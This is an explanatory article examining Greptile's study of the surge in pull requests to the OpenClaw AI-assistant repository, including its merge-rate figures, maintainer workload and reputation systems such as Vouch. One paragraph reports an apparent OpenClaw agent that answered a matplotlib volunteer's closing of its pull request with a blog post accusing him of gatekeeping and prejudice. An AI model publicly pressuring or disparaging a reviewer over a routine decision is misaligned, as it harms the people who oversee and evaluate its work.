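# Greptile's study of pull requests on OpenClaw and what it shows about open-source contribution

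## OpenClaw, pull requests and the company behind the study

OpenClaw is a free AI assistant that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It is open source, so anyone may read its code, copy it and propose changes to it. Its address on GitHub, the website that hosts much of the world's open-source software, is openclaw/openclaw, and a change proposed there is called a pull request (PR). According to *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026), the number of pull requests rose from two a week to 3,400 a week between December 2025 and February 2026, and the share that the project accepted fell from about 48% to under 9.3%. Rahul Bathija works at Greptile, a company that sells automated code review, and presents these numbers as a preview of what open-source contribution in general may look like.

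### How a pull request works

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of every change to them. Someone outside the project who knows how to fix a bug can't change the repository directly, but they can make a personal copy, called a fork, and change that. GitHub's help page *Pull requests* explains that nobody needs the project's permission to do this, and that it is popular in open source because newcomers can start work without arranging anything first. When the fix is ready, the contributor opens a pull request, which asks the project to pull the change into its own code. The pull request has its own web page, with a description of the change, a discussion thread, the results of automated tests and a list of every altered line.

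Anyone can join the discussion of a pull request on a public project, but far fewer people can decide whether to accept it. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists the permissions for each role. Everyone has read access to a public project, which is enough to send a pull request from a fork or review someone else's. Closing other people's pull requests requires the "triage" role, one level up. Accepting a pull request, or merging it, requires "write" access or higher. The people who can merge are the project's maintainers, and everyone else who proposes changes is an outside contributor.

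At any moment a pull request is in one of three states:

- **Merged:** a maintainer has accepted the change, and it is now part of the project's code.
- **Closed:** the discussion ended without a merge. Usually a maintainer has turned the change down, though authors can also withdraw their own. GitHub's *Merging a pull request* has one sentence on this outcome: if you don't want the changes, you can close the pull request.
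- **Open:** nobody has done either yet.

(There is also a draft, an open pull request whose author has marked it as unfinished. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists it as a separate status, because nobody can merge a draft.)

A pull request can stay open indefinitely. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a handbook for newcomers, lists getting no response as the first possible outcome of a contribution. It suggests a polite reminder after a week and warns that an answer may never come. This affects any statistic about acceptance because a pull request submitted yesterday and one that no maintainer will ever read both count as open, not rejected.

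Merging a pull request takes a couple of clicks, but deciding whether to merge it takes time. Automated tests catch some mistakes, but a reviewer still has to work out whether the change works as described, whether it breaks anything the tests don't cover, and whether the maintainers want it. Even a good feature can be worth rejecting, because the maintainers will have to keep it working long after its author has left. As Open Source Guides reminds contributors, every contribution, however small, needs someone else's review, and many projects have more requests than people to deal with them.

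That shortage is older than AI agents. When GitHub introduced the triage role in *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019), it explained that answering everyone can become a full-time job on top of the work a maintainer already does. OBS Project's *A maintainer's guide on how to contribute to an open source project* calls OBS, a program for recording and streaming video, a relatively large project, and it receives 30 to 50 pull requests a month. At ten minutes each, fifty pull requests take about one working day. OpenClaw's 3,400 a week would take about 567 hours, which is full-time work for fourteen people.

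### What a coding agent does

For most of GitHub's history the effort of writing a change limited how many arrived. To fix a bug in unfamiliar code, a person had to find the right file, understand it, write the fix and test it, and this usually took longer than the review did. (Not always: a careless change can take minutes to write and hours to untangle.)

A coding agent does most of that work for the contributor. It is a language model that can search files, edit them and run commands on a computer. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin are well-known examples. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as "the app crashes when I paste an empty message, please fix it". The agent searches the repository for the code that handles messages, edits it, runs the tests, reads any errors and revises its edit until the tests pass. It can then write the title and description and open the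 pull request. The user may have typed only one sentence and may not understand any of the resulting code.

Running agents costs money because AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. The bills can be enormous. In *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, Cawley (2026) reported that sum for a single month, though Steinberger's employer, OpenAI, could afford it. One small fix costs a tiny fraction of that, and the sender pays only for writing the change, not for the maintainer's attention.

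A contributor also doesn't have to start from a bug of their own. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), an interview with the people who run the project, maintainer Josh Lehman describes contributors with several hundred pull requests each, who ran "automated software factories" that mined everything for issues to fix. Another maintainer, Vincent Koc, describes a more welcome effect. He says a good proportion of the first-time contributions OpenClaw merged came from people who aren't developers but had a specific problem to solve.

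Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a person was involved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts a case from February 2026 at matplotlib, a long-established Python library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun, apparently an OpenClaw agent, opened a pull request with a minor speed improvement, in reply to an issue labelled as suitable for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who sorts and reviews matplotlib's incoming pull requests, closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice, and later posted an apology. Willison notes that some readers doubted how autonomous the agent was, since its owner could easily have told it to do all this. Shambaugh's work was much the same either way. The case also shows that OpenClaw, a project that receives pull requests from agents, is itself an agent that can send them.

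### From weekend project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It began as a relay that let an AI model answer WhatsApp messages, and was first called Warelay. Willison later used a script to trace its names through the project's records. It became CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Bathija's December figure of two pull requests a week therefore dates from a time when the project had a name almost nobody would recognise. In the announcement of the OpenClaw name, Steinberger wrote that he dropped "Clawdbot" after lawyers for Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, asked him to reconsider the pun on "Claude", and that he replaced "Moltbot" because it was a little awkward to say.

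The renamings happened in the same days that the project suddenly became famous. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the project took off after a post on the technology news site Hacker News in late January. Steinberger wrote in his announcement that it had drawn over 100,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 2 million visitors in a single week. He also wrote that the project had grown far beyond what he could maintain alone. He had spent the last few days adding maintainers to handle an "insane influx" of pull requests and issues, and was still working out how to pay them.

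According to Fortune (2026), Steinberger announced on 15 February that he was joining OpenAI. He had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project's server. In his post, he promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open and independent, and mentioned that OpenAI already sponsored the project. The foundation was set up some months later. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, by Osawa and Drew, describes volunteers trying to keep up with demand in the meantime.

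The project had no full-time staff in February, when pull requests reached 3,400 a week. By the summer, the OpenClaw Foundation had launched as an American non-profit, with six engineers and four people in operations as the project's first full-time staff. OpenAI is one of its major donors, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions.

### How big it is, and what "fastest-growing" means

The three snapshots of the project's size come from Willison in February, GitHub's interview page in August, and Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026), a page on a site that tracks popular repositories, in November. A commit is one recorded change to the code. GitHub counts people as contributors only if they have at least one commit in the project, so the count leaves out the many whose pull requests failed.

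| Date | Stars | Contributors | Commits | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 February 2026 | 196,000 | 600 | 10,000 | Willison |
| 26 August 2026 | about 388,000 | no figure | over 80,000 | GitHub |
| 15 November 2026 | 394,500 | 2,390 | no figure | Trendshift |

Bathija, GitHub and the foundation all call OpenClaw the fastest-growing project or repository in GitHub's history, but the record is for stars. Tianzhou reports in *OpenClaw Surpasses Linux to Become the 14th Most-Starred GitHub Project* that OpenClaw had 224,000 stars, against 218,000 for the kernel of the Linux operating system, and had collected them faster than any project before it. People can star a project with one click, without ever having run it. Linux runs on every Android phone and most of the world's servers, so the star counts don't show that OpenClaw had more users. The foundation also reports 4.5 million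 new "claws" a week, which may measure use, but it doesn't define a claw.

People also tend to leave their stars in place after they lose interest. At the end of August, Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, wrote that the fervour around the project had cooled substantially since its peak in March. The star total has still crept up since. Work on the code did not slow in the same way. In the 61 days to 15 November, Trendshift recorded only 4,855 new stars, about 80 a day, but 31,660 merged pull requests, about 520 a day. That is more merged in an average week than the 3,400 that arrived in one week in February. These figures don't show that the project has become more willing to accept outsiders' work, because maintainers also use pull requests for their own changes and Trendshift's total does not separate the two.

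### Greptile's place in the story

Greptile builds AI agents that review pull requests for projects including OpenClaw, which also uses other automated reviewers. Bathija states Greptile's role at the outset and calls it a "front row seat".

Because Greptile handles OpenClaw's pull requests as they come in, it is likely to notice things an outsider would miss, such as a contributor who sends one every few seconds. The repository is public, so anyone can check how many pull requests it received, who sent them, when, and what became of them without relying on Greptile. But Greptile is also a participant in the project it studies. If its agents' comments influence what the maintainers merge, then the merge rate in the study is partly a product of Greptile's own work. Bathija doesn't discuss how large that effect might be.

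Greptile sells code review, so it benefits commercially if maintainers believe that they face more pull requests than people can read and that most of them are poor. Bathija's argument is consistent with that interest. Bathija describes many of OpenClaw's pull requests as "low-effort slop", expects other projects to see the same, and predicts new tools for identity, reputation and the validation of contributions. An invitation to see Greptile in action appears directly below this argument. However, the one tool that Bathija presents as a solution is Vouch, a system for vouching for contributors that is unconnected to Greptile.

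There is no doubt that OpenClaw was flooded with pull requests. Steinberger was complaining about it in January, months before the study, and his fellow maintainers also described it to GitHub. (GitHub has products to sell too, and one maintainer in that interview praises its Copilot for reviewing pull requests.) Greptile's commercial interest is a stronger reason for suspicion when Bathija interprets the counts. A low merge rate can mean that the contributions were bad, but it can also mean that a handful of volunteers had enough reading for fourteen people.

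## What Greptile counted

Bathija's short post contains about a dozen numbers and three conclusions. Most of the numbers are merge rates, the share of pull requests that the maintainers merged. One of the rates is for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what the program does.

| What Bathija counted | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Pull requests a week, December 2025 | 2 |
| Pull requests a week, February 2026 | 3,400 |
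| Merge rate before the spike | about 48% |
| Merge rate after the spike | under 9.3% |
| Pull requests from one contributor in a single day | 106, with a median gap of three seconds |
| Merge rate for first-time contributors | 8.2% |
| Merge rate for contributors with 2 to 5 pull requests | 10.3% |
| Merge rate for contributors with 5 or more | 18.6% |
| Merge rate for new features | 9% |
| Merge rate for refactors | 35% |

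Bathija also describes three cases in which several people sent OpenClaw the same change. More than ten tried to add SearXNG, an open-source search engine, as a search provider, and four used the same title. Six people fixed the same bug in the language and region settings for Brave Search, and two of them submitted their fixes under identical titles 94 minutes apart. Five found the same deadlock (a fault that leaves parts of a program waiting for each other forever) in the code that runs agents.

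Bathija concludes from the merge rates of the three groups of contributors that projects will have to judge pull requests partly by who sent them. Bathija expects pull requests to change as email did. In 2000, the ILOVEYOU worm infected 45 million computers in a day because sending an email cost almost nothing and people trusted what they received. Today, an email's chance of reaching an inbox depends on the sender's identity and history.

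"Linus's law" is the saying that given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. Bathija argues from the duplicates that more eyeballs won't help much if everyone uses the same few coding agents and gives them the same prompts. Bathija also takes the nearly fourfold gap between features and refactors as a sign that the contributions that survive review are increasingly the ones an agent can't make alone, reasoning that a person can't reorganise code well without a deep understanding of how it already works.

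Some of these conclusions have stronger evidence than others. The duplicates involve at least 21 people, who would account for well under 1% of the pull requests in a single February week. The duplicates show that this kind of duplication happened, but not how common it was.

The 106 pull requests in a day are also a single case. The median gap between them was three seconds, which means that at least 53 of the 105 gaps lasted three seconds or less. Nobody can read a change and submit it that quickly, so a script almost certainly sent them. But an agent could have spent hours preparing the changes before the script submitted them, so the speed is weaker evidence of low effort than of automation.

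### A lower rate and many more merges

The maintainers merged far more pull requests in February than in December, even though the merge rate fell from 48% to 9.3%. In December, 48% of two pull requests a week is about one merge a week. In February, 9.3% of 3,400 is about 316 a week, or 45 a day, which is an upper limit because Bathija writes "fewer than 9.3%". The rate fell because submissions rose 1,700-fold while merges rose about 330-fold. To keep the rate at 48%, the maintainers would have had to merge 1,632 pull requests a week.

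The 48% merge rate is also much less certain than the 9.3%, because so few pull requests arrived before the spike. If it represents 12 merged out of 25, for example, a standard 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that count) runs from roughly 30% to 67%. Even 30% is more than three times 9.3%, so the fall is too large to be an accident of the small sample, but it could be anywhere from about threefold to sevenfold.

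The 48% can't come from December alone, either. At two a week, December would have brought about nine pull requests, and merging four of nine gives 44%, while merging five gives 56%. The smallest number of pull requests that could give a rate that rounds to 48% is 21, with ten merged. At two a week, 21 would take more than ten weeks to arrive, and the project only began in November. So the period "before the spike" probably runs well into January, when more than two a week were arriving.

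The volume looks about right. In *State of the Claw*, a talk from when the project was five months old, Steinberger put the total at close to 30,000 pull requests. Nine weeks at February's rate of 3,400 a week would produce about that many, so the rate over the following two months must have been similar or not much lower.

The rate may have dropped by the time Bathija's post came out. A daily activity report from OpenClaw (2026) for 11 May, three days after the post, shows 131 pull requests opened across all of the project's repositories. February's rate works out at 486 a day for the main repository alone. One Monday in May is thin evidence, and the report covers only what its generator could see. (As OpenClaw's *Reports And Data* explains, the generator draws on GitHub activity and archives of the project's chats.)

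The project could merge more than 316 pull requests a week. Trendshift's autumn figures, which include the maintainers' own changes, come to about 3,600 a week.

### The missing frequent contributors

The three groups of contributors overlap at exactly five pull requests, presumably by mistake. Their merge rates are also hard to reconcile with the overall rate.

If the three groups cover everyone, the overall merge rate must be an average of their rates, weighted by how many pull requests each group sent. The overall rate, 9.3%, is close to the first-timers' 8.2% and a long way from the frequent contributors' 18.6%. So the frequent contributors can't have sent very many. Their share is as large as it can be if nobody at all sent between two and five. Call that share *c*:

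8.2 × (1 − *c*) + 18.6 × *c* = 9.3

This gives *c* = 1.1 ÷ 10.4, or about 0.106. People with five or more pull requests therefore opened at most about 11% of the total, or 360 of the 3,400 in a February week. Each pull request from someone in the middle group lowers that maximum.

This is surprising because frequent contributors, by definition, send many pull requests. One person with 50 pull requests counts for as much as 50 people with one each. The contributor who sent 106 in a day would have filled 29% of a week's allowance of 360. Lehman described to GitHub people with several hundred pull requests each. If they averaged 300, ten or eleven of them would account for the frequent contributors' whole share of the 30,000 in Steinberger's talk, leaving none for the maintainers or other regular contributors.

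Other open-source AI projects rely more on repeat contributors than OpenClaw does. A former product manager writing as dparkmit (2026) analysed about 143,000 pull requests from outsiders to eighteen such projects in *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip*. Maintainers merged roughly 84,000 of them, from about 22,500 people, but only one in six of those people had more than one merged. The rest had one each, so the repeat contributors wrote more than three quarters of the merged pull requests. A similar calculation for OpenClaw shows that people with two or more pull requests wrote at most 58% of the merged work.

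It could still be true. OpenClaw became famous within days, and it may really have drawn tens of thousands of people who each tried once. But there are several ways of counting that would make the puzzle disappear:

- Bathija may have averaged over people instead of pull requests. Someone with 300 failed pull requests would then count once, like everybody else, and the group rates would no longer have to average out to 9.3%.
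- The group rates may cover a longer period than the overall rate. If they include weeks when the maintainers merged more, frequent contributors could have sent well over 11%.
- The overall rate may leave out the maintainers' own pull requests while the group rates include them.
- "First-timer" may describe the pull request and not the person. dparkmit counts this way, so that everybody's first attempt goes into the first-time figure, however many follow. This moves some of the frequent contributors' work into the other groups, though the sender of 106 would still have about a hundred left over.

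The choice between these affects what the 18.6% means. If it is an average over pull requests, a single contributor can change it a lot. The largest possible frequent group in a February week would have 360 pull requests, 67 of them merged. If that group included the batch of 106 and the maintainers closed every one, the group's merge rate without the batch would be 26%.

### What Bathija doesn't report

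Bathija doesn't give the dates the data cover or the number of pull requests in them. The post doesn't explain how the study treats open pull requests, whether it includes the maintainers' own, how it sorts changes into features and refactors, or how it recognises AI-written pull requests. The post comes with no dataset or code.

Bathija's post covers rejected pull requests but lacks the methodological detail of two earlier studies by Greptile co-founders. *Rise of the Overnight Agents* (Gupta, 2026), published on the same company blog three days before Bathija's post, examines AI-written pull requests. It gives date windows and sample sizes, includes the tables behind its charts and lists the method's shortcomings. A year before that, Kameswaran (2025), in *Do Larger PRs Get Merged Faster?*, described a sample of about 24,300 merged pull requests from about 100 organisations. Kameswaran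 names the absence of rejected pull requests as a weakness and says a follow-up on them is likely.

Of these gaps, the one about open pull requests could matter a great deal. A merge rate is commonly calculated by dividing merged pull requests either by all those opened or by only those merged or closed, which gives the decided-only rate. dparkmit uses decided-only rates and reports separately how many pull requests are still waiting. At Ollama, a tool for running AI models on one's own computer, maintainers merged 16% of the first-time pull requests from 2026 that they had decided on. But 71% of all those opened were still waiting, so the merge rate for all of them was under 5%.

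OpenClaw also had a large backlog. VectorCertain (2026), a company that sells AI analysis, counted 3,434 open pull requests in mid-February, about a week's worth at Bathija's rate. How much this distorts the 9.3% depends on the dates of Bathija's count, which are missing. If, for example, Bathija counted a single week in February soon after it ended, and 2,000 of its 3,400 pull requests were still open, the 316 merged would be 23% of those decided. "Under 9.3%" would then mostly reflect how recent the data were.

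If the data extend into the spring, the effect is much smaller. Ecosyste.ms' *openclaw/clawsweeper-state* (2026), a copy of the project's triage dashboard, lists 6,756 open items in the main repository on 1 May, counting bug reports and pull requests together. Even if all of them were pull requests, and the total were only the 30,000 from Steinberger's talk, the rate among decided pull requests would be about 12%. The post was published in May, so the longer period seems more likely, but that is a guess.

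Including or excluding the maintainers' own pull requests could change the conclusion about reputation. Maintainers send many pull requests, so they would fall in the group with five or more, and they can merge their own work. If maintainers sent a tenth of that group's pull requests and all of those were merged, the merge rate for the outsiders in the group would be 9.6%. That is slightly below the 10.3% for people with two to five, so the apparent reward for experience would disappear.

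Insiders' pull requests do get merged far more often in at least one other community. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) covers nf-core, whose members maintain software for analysing scientific data. Its comparison of merge outcomes excludes open pull requests. After adjusting for other features, it reports an odds ratio of 18.89 for pull requests by members or owners. That would turn a one-in-ten chance of merging into about two in three.

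It's less clear how many of OpenClaw's pull requests come from insiders. OpenClaw's report for 11 May credits Steinberger with 70 merged pull requests, while Bathija's figures imply about 45 a day for the whole project in February. But the report doesn't make clear whether Steinberger wrote those 70 or only merged them. It attributes 77 pull-request actions to him, so he seems to have opened at most seven that day. Many of the 70 were probably other people's work, or his own from earlier days.

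The maintainers' agents also contribute. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger runs 100 AI agents*, Steinberger's team of about three keeps roughly 100 copies of Codex running, and some open pull requests on their own. Others listen in on meetings and start work on features the team discusses.

The same uncertainty affects refactors. OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow* describes Barnacle, a bot that applies fixed rules to incoming pull requests. It may label, comment on or close a refactor-only pull request that has no link showing a maintainer's involvement. Outsiders therefore need backing from inside the project, which maintainers already have, though the rule may be newer than the pull requests Bathija counted. The 35% merge rate for refactors could reflect a deep understanding of the code, as Bathija believes, but it could also reflect who wrote them or who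 had asked for them.

Bathija doesn't explain the post's method for telling refactors from features. The easiest way would be to read the titles, since many contributors start theirs with a conventional tag, such as "feat" for "feature" in the four identical SearXNG titles. But this would miss some changes, because the copy of the dashboard on Ecosyste.ms also has titles that identify a part of the program but not the type of change, such as "media: add shared filename decoder". The tags also only show how the contributor or their agent described the change.

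Greptile published no merge rate for bug fixes, although two of Bathija's three duplicate cases are bug fixes. The published rates do allow an inference about them. Features merged at 9%, refactors at 35%, and all pull requests together at 9.3%. If these rates cover the same pull requests and refactors made up more than about 3% of the total, then even allowing for rounding, the remaining kinds, including bug fixes, must on average have merged less often than features. That would fit poorly with Bathija's contrast between understanding an existing system and building something new, because fixing a bug usually requires understanding the code that contains it.

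Testing Bathija's last conclusion, about what agents can't do alone, requires knowing which pull requests agents wrote. Bathija writes that agents often produced the low-effort ones but doesn't give a share. Gupta's post shows how hard it is to identify agents' work. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Greptile's wider data had a bot as their official author, but nearly 20% of those from March had a footer naming an agent such as Claude or Devin as co-author. Codex leaves no footer, so Gupta searched for branch names starting with "codex/", as Codex's usually do, and found 32,000 in March alone. Gupta calls the combined result a floor, since contributors can delete footers or rename branches.

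Nobody can compare the merge rates of agents and people on OpenClaw, for refactors or any other kind of pull request, without a similar classification. Agents could have written most of the refactors even if refactors are merged more often, especially if the maintainers' own agents wrote many of them.

Anyone who recalculated the rates from OpenClaw's public repository would have to guess at each of these choices, and couldn't be sure they were measuring what Greptile measured. In the same month, PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, published a count of its own pull requests with the raw data, *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026). A reader soon asked why the number of merged pull requests had dropped to zero around February 2022. The person who had posted the figures had no good answer but suspected the project's automation.

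## The case for filtering contributors by reputation

OpenClaw received far more pull requests in February than its maintainers could read, whatever the exact merge rate was, so they had to choose which ones to look at. Bathija expects projects to choose partly by sender, as email providers do. Bathija's post explains why in only a few sentences, but there is a good argument for filtering this way.

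When writing a change took hours, a pull request was itself some evidence of quality, because people who didn't understand the code mostly didn't send one. Agents have removed that filter and made good and bad changes look alike. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of the AI rules of 67 open-source projects and communities, quotes a complaint from Metasploit, a security-testing tool, about AI-assisted submissions that looked neat but "did nothing it said it did". A maintainer can only find that out by reviewing the change. If a review takes ten minutes, as in the OBS example, maintainers spend about 108 minutes reviewing for every change they accept at a merge rate of 9.3%, compared with 21 minutes at the old rate of 48%.

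Maintainers can check a contributor's record in seconds, before reading any code, and an agent can't improve that record by writing a more polished pull request description. The record is therefore worth checking first, even if it predicts only a little about the contributor's next pull request.

Bathija describes OpenClaw's higher merge rates for frequent contributors as filtering by reputation. Maintainers could have produced those rates without considering who submitted each change, because frequent contributors may write better changes. That would also support filtering by reputation, since checking a contributor's name is useful only if it helps predict the quality of their work.

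### How email came to judge senders

The original email protocol let any computer send a message to any other under any sender's address. A spammer could send a million messages for little more than the price of one, and make money if a handful of people bought something. Receivers built up their defences over about fifteen years.

Blocklists came first, in the late 1990s. A blocklist is a shared list of the internet addresses of computers known to send spam. When a computer connects to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up its address and can disconnect before accepting any messages. This is quick, but spammers evaded it by moving to new addresses, and later to networks of thousands of hijacked home computers. Blocklists also blocked mail from innocent people who shared a mail server with a spammer.

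Content filters examine the message instead. Early ones searched for fixed phrases, and from about 2002 many learned from mail that users had already sorted. These filters count how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. If a word is in 20% of someone's spam and 1% of their other mail, finding it in a message makes the odds of spam 20 times higher. The filter combines the results for many words into one probability. Spammers responded with misspellings, pictures of text and paragraphs of harmless prose.

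A receiver also couldn't keep a record of how example.com behaved while anybody could claim to be example.com. Three standards deal with forgery, each using information that the owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @) publishes for receivers to look up.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiver checks whether the server that is connecting is on it.
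- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature to each message. The receiver checks it with the domain's public key, which shows that the domain really signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the "From" address that the reader sees. A message can pass SPF or DKIM for some other domain, so DMARC requires at least one of them to pass for the domain in that address. Owners can also ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

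A spammer can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks with a domain bought that morning. But once receivers can verify a domain, they can track its history and use it to score the domain's reputation. Email providers track how often a domain sends mail to addresses that don't exist and how many recipients mark its mail as spam. New domains have no history, so businesses usually start with small mailings and build up. Since 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users 5,000 or more messages a day to set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%.

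Email providers scan the message as well as checking the sender's identity and history, because criminals take over accounts with excellent histories. Bathija therefore goes too far in treating delivery as dependent only on the sender.

People must log in to GitHub to open a pull request, so it doesn't have email's problem with forged senders. But a maintainer can't tell from the account name whether a person or an agent is using the account, and there is no standard reputation score for contributors.

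### Why Ghostty started vouching

Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, built Vouch, the system Bathija recommends. He made it for Ghostty, his terminal emulator (a program that provides a window for typing commands).

Hashimoto had tried milder measures first, starting with asking contributors to disclose any use of AI. Within weeks, about half of Ghostty's pull requests included a disclosure, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. He also told SpecStory about a contributor who left the community after harsh feedback on a poor pull request. He said he would have been more patient ten years earlier, but bad contributions now arrived so often that he lost patience immediately.

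On 22 January 2026, he tightened the rules in a post under his username, mitchellh (2026). Outsiders could use AI only for issues the maintainers had already accepted. He would close other AI-generated pull requests at once and ban people who sent bad ones. He blamed agents for removing the "natural effort-based backpressure" on careless work, and estimated that the amount of bad material had grown at least tenfold. In *the driver not the car*, 1984commitlog quotes the policy's first wording, under which bad AI drivers would be "banned and ridiculed in public".

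Maintainers still had to open each pull request to see whether it broke these rules. Vouch, which Hashimoto put on GitHub two weeks later, checks the author first.

Under Ghostty's contribution guide, first-time contributors must now post a short request explaining what they want to change and why, in their own voice and without AI. If a maintainer replies "!vouch", the contributor can send pull requests from then on. A bot closes pull requests from everyone else. People who had contributed before Vouch existed had to apply like newcomers. People who repeatedly break the rules or send poor work go on a public list of "denounced" users, and bots close whatever they post afterwards.

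None of this bans AI-written code. The guide's most important rule is that contributors must be able to explain their changes without help from AI. The AI policy, partly reproduced in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), also requires them to name the tool they used and say how much of the work it did. Maintainers are exempt from the AI rules on the basis of sender reputation. Ghostty's *AI POLICY* says they have proved they can be trusted to use good judgement.

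### How Vouch works

Vouch uses a text file in the project's repository, with one username on each line, rather than calculating a score. A minus sign before a name means the project has denounced that person, and a reason can follow (the documentation's example is "Submitted AI slop"). Anyone who isn't in the file counts as unknown.

When somebody opens a pull request, an automated job looks up the author and lets through bots and people with write access. For everyone else, the result depends on the project's settings. Ghostty closes pull requests from both unknown and denounced people, but a project can instead block only denounced people, or report an author's status without closing anything. Hashimoto also lets each project decide what someone must do to earn a vouch.

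Maintainers vouch for people or denounce them by commenting on an issue or discussion. At first this required write access. ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), a copy of the project's page from mid-February, shows that the default had expanded to include people with the triage role. A project can also name its own list of people who may vouch. People who have been vouched for can't automatically vouch for others, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* notes.

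Projects can also share their decisions. If project A tells Vouch to read project B's list, A can automatically trust the people B trusts, and it can block the people B has denounced. Hashimoto hopes this will grow into a "web of trust" among projects with similar values. In a February update, he also let an organisation with many repositories keep a single list for all of them.

Vouch attracted attention quickly, but few projects seem to have adopted it. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, linked to it on 7 February, and it had 3,024 stars nine days later. That month rosslazer, a programmer who wrote a crawler to gather every Vouch list on GitHub, reported "so little adoption of vouch" in *Show HN*. There doesn't seem to be a later count. In September, Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, used the AI policies of 209 projects to find examples of projects that restrict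 outside code while their own maintainers use agents. Ghostty is the only example that uses vouching, while the others closed pull requests to the public or accept them by invitation. These examples are not a census, but they don't suggest that Vouch has become common. Most projects may have no AI rules at all, since Hora and Robbes found them in only 118 of 1,000 popular repositories.

Some projects have borrowed Ghostty's language without adopting its list. SearXNG, the search engine that many people tried to add to OpenClaw, uses the same heading about denouncing bad AI drivers in its *AI POLICY*, but the penalty is an ordinary block.

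### Ghostty's departure from GitHub

Bathija mentions that Hashimoto decided to take Ghostty off GitHub even though Vouch was working well. Since this comes straight after a passage about AI slop, a reader could easily assume that the slop drove him away. The reason was outages. Hashimoto (2026), in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*, wrote that he had spent a month marking an X on each date when a GitHub failure disrupted his work, and almost every day had one. On the day he wrote the post, a fault in GitHub Actions, the service that runs projects' automated jobs, had kept him from reviewing pull requests for about two hours. (Vouch's checks on GitHub run on the same service.)

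He planned to move in stages and leave a read-only copy behind, and he was still talking to several possible hosts. The move was apparently unfinished six months later, because the release notes for Ghostty's *1.4.0* (2026), dated 27 October, still link to pull requests and security notices on GitHub.

The same notes credit 172 contributors over seven months, all after Vouch's launch. So a project can require vouching and still have many contributors. Nobody has published how many people gave up when they saw the requirement, or how many would have contributed without it.

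### Does the comparison with email hold?

Bathija's own example, the ILOVEYOU worm, is a poor argument for judging senders. The worm arrived in May 2000 as an email attachment that looked like a text file. Opening it ran a script that overwrote the victim's files and mailed a copy of the worm to everyone in their Outlook address book. Many of the next victims opened the supposed love letter because it came from a friend or colleague. SPF, DKIM and DMARC didn't exist yet, but they wouldn't have helped, because the messages really did come from the accounts they appeared to come from. The following month, Microsoft updated Outlook to block attachments that could run programs, whoever had sent them, and to warn users when a program tried to read their address book.

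The worm illustrates Bathija's other point, that people get flooded with messages when sending is nearly free. But it spread because recipients trusted the senders, and Microsoft's fix was to examine what they sent.

Similarly, a vouched open-source contributor could start letting an agent work unsupervised, and their work could get worse while their reputation stayed the same. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that a familiar contributor's change may be mostly AI-generated, while a stranger may have carefully checked what their agent wrote. On this view, reputation still matters, but it can't fully replace evidence about the particular change.

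Vouch's defenders have a good reply, which is that a vouch only gets a pull request as far as review. It's FOSS reports the project's answer to the worry that a skilled manipulator could talk their way in: a reviewer would still have to merge the code. ILOVEYOU did its damage as soon as someone opened it, whereas a bad pull request from a vouched person mostly costs a reviewer's time. And since a vouched user can't normally vouch for others, one mistake doesn't spread from friend to friend as the worm did. (Shared lists bring some of that risk back, because a mistake at one project can then travel to the others.)

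Scale is a bigger problem for the analogy. Large email providers handle billions of messages a day. A business that sends Gmail users 5,000 a day will reach the 0.3% limit with 15 complaints, so Gmail can soon tell a good sender from a bad one. A contributor may send a software project only one or two pull requests. Suppose every pull request to OpenClaw has a 9.3% chance of being merged, independently of the others. Then an average contributor has a 75% chance of having none of their first three merged, so a maintainer learns very little from three failures. The chance of an average contributor failing every time only falls below 5% after 31 attempts. Successes are more informative, because an average contributor would have their first two pull requests merged less than 1% of the time.

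This favours allowlists over blocklists, as does the fact that GitHub accounts are free. Someone on a blocklist can come back under a new name, but that doesn't help at a project that closes every pull request from people who aren't on its allowlist.

Projects can share lists to get more data about each person, but a vouch means different things in different projects. On Ghostty's list, it means that a maintainer liked someone's short introduction, which doesn't show that the person writes good code. Rosslazer tried to turn the lists into a score by giving more weight to vouches from projects with more stars, but a commenter objected that people could raise their scores by creating their own repositories. If projects also share denouncements, one maintainer's unfair judgement could shut someone out of many projects at once, much as email blocklists blocked innocent people who shared a server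 with a spammer.

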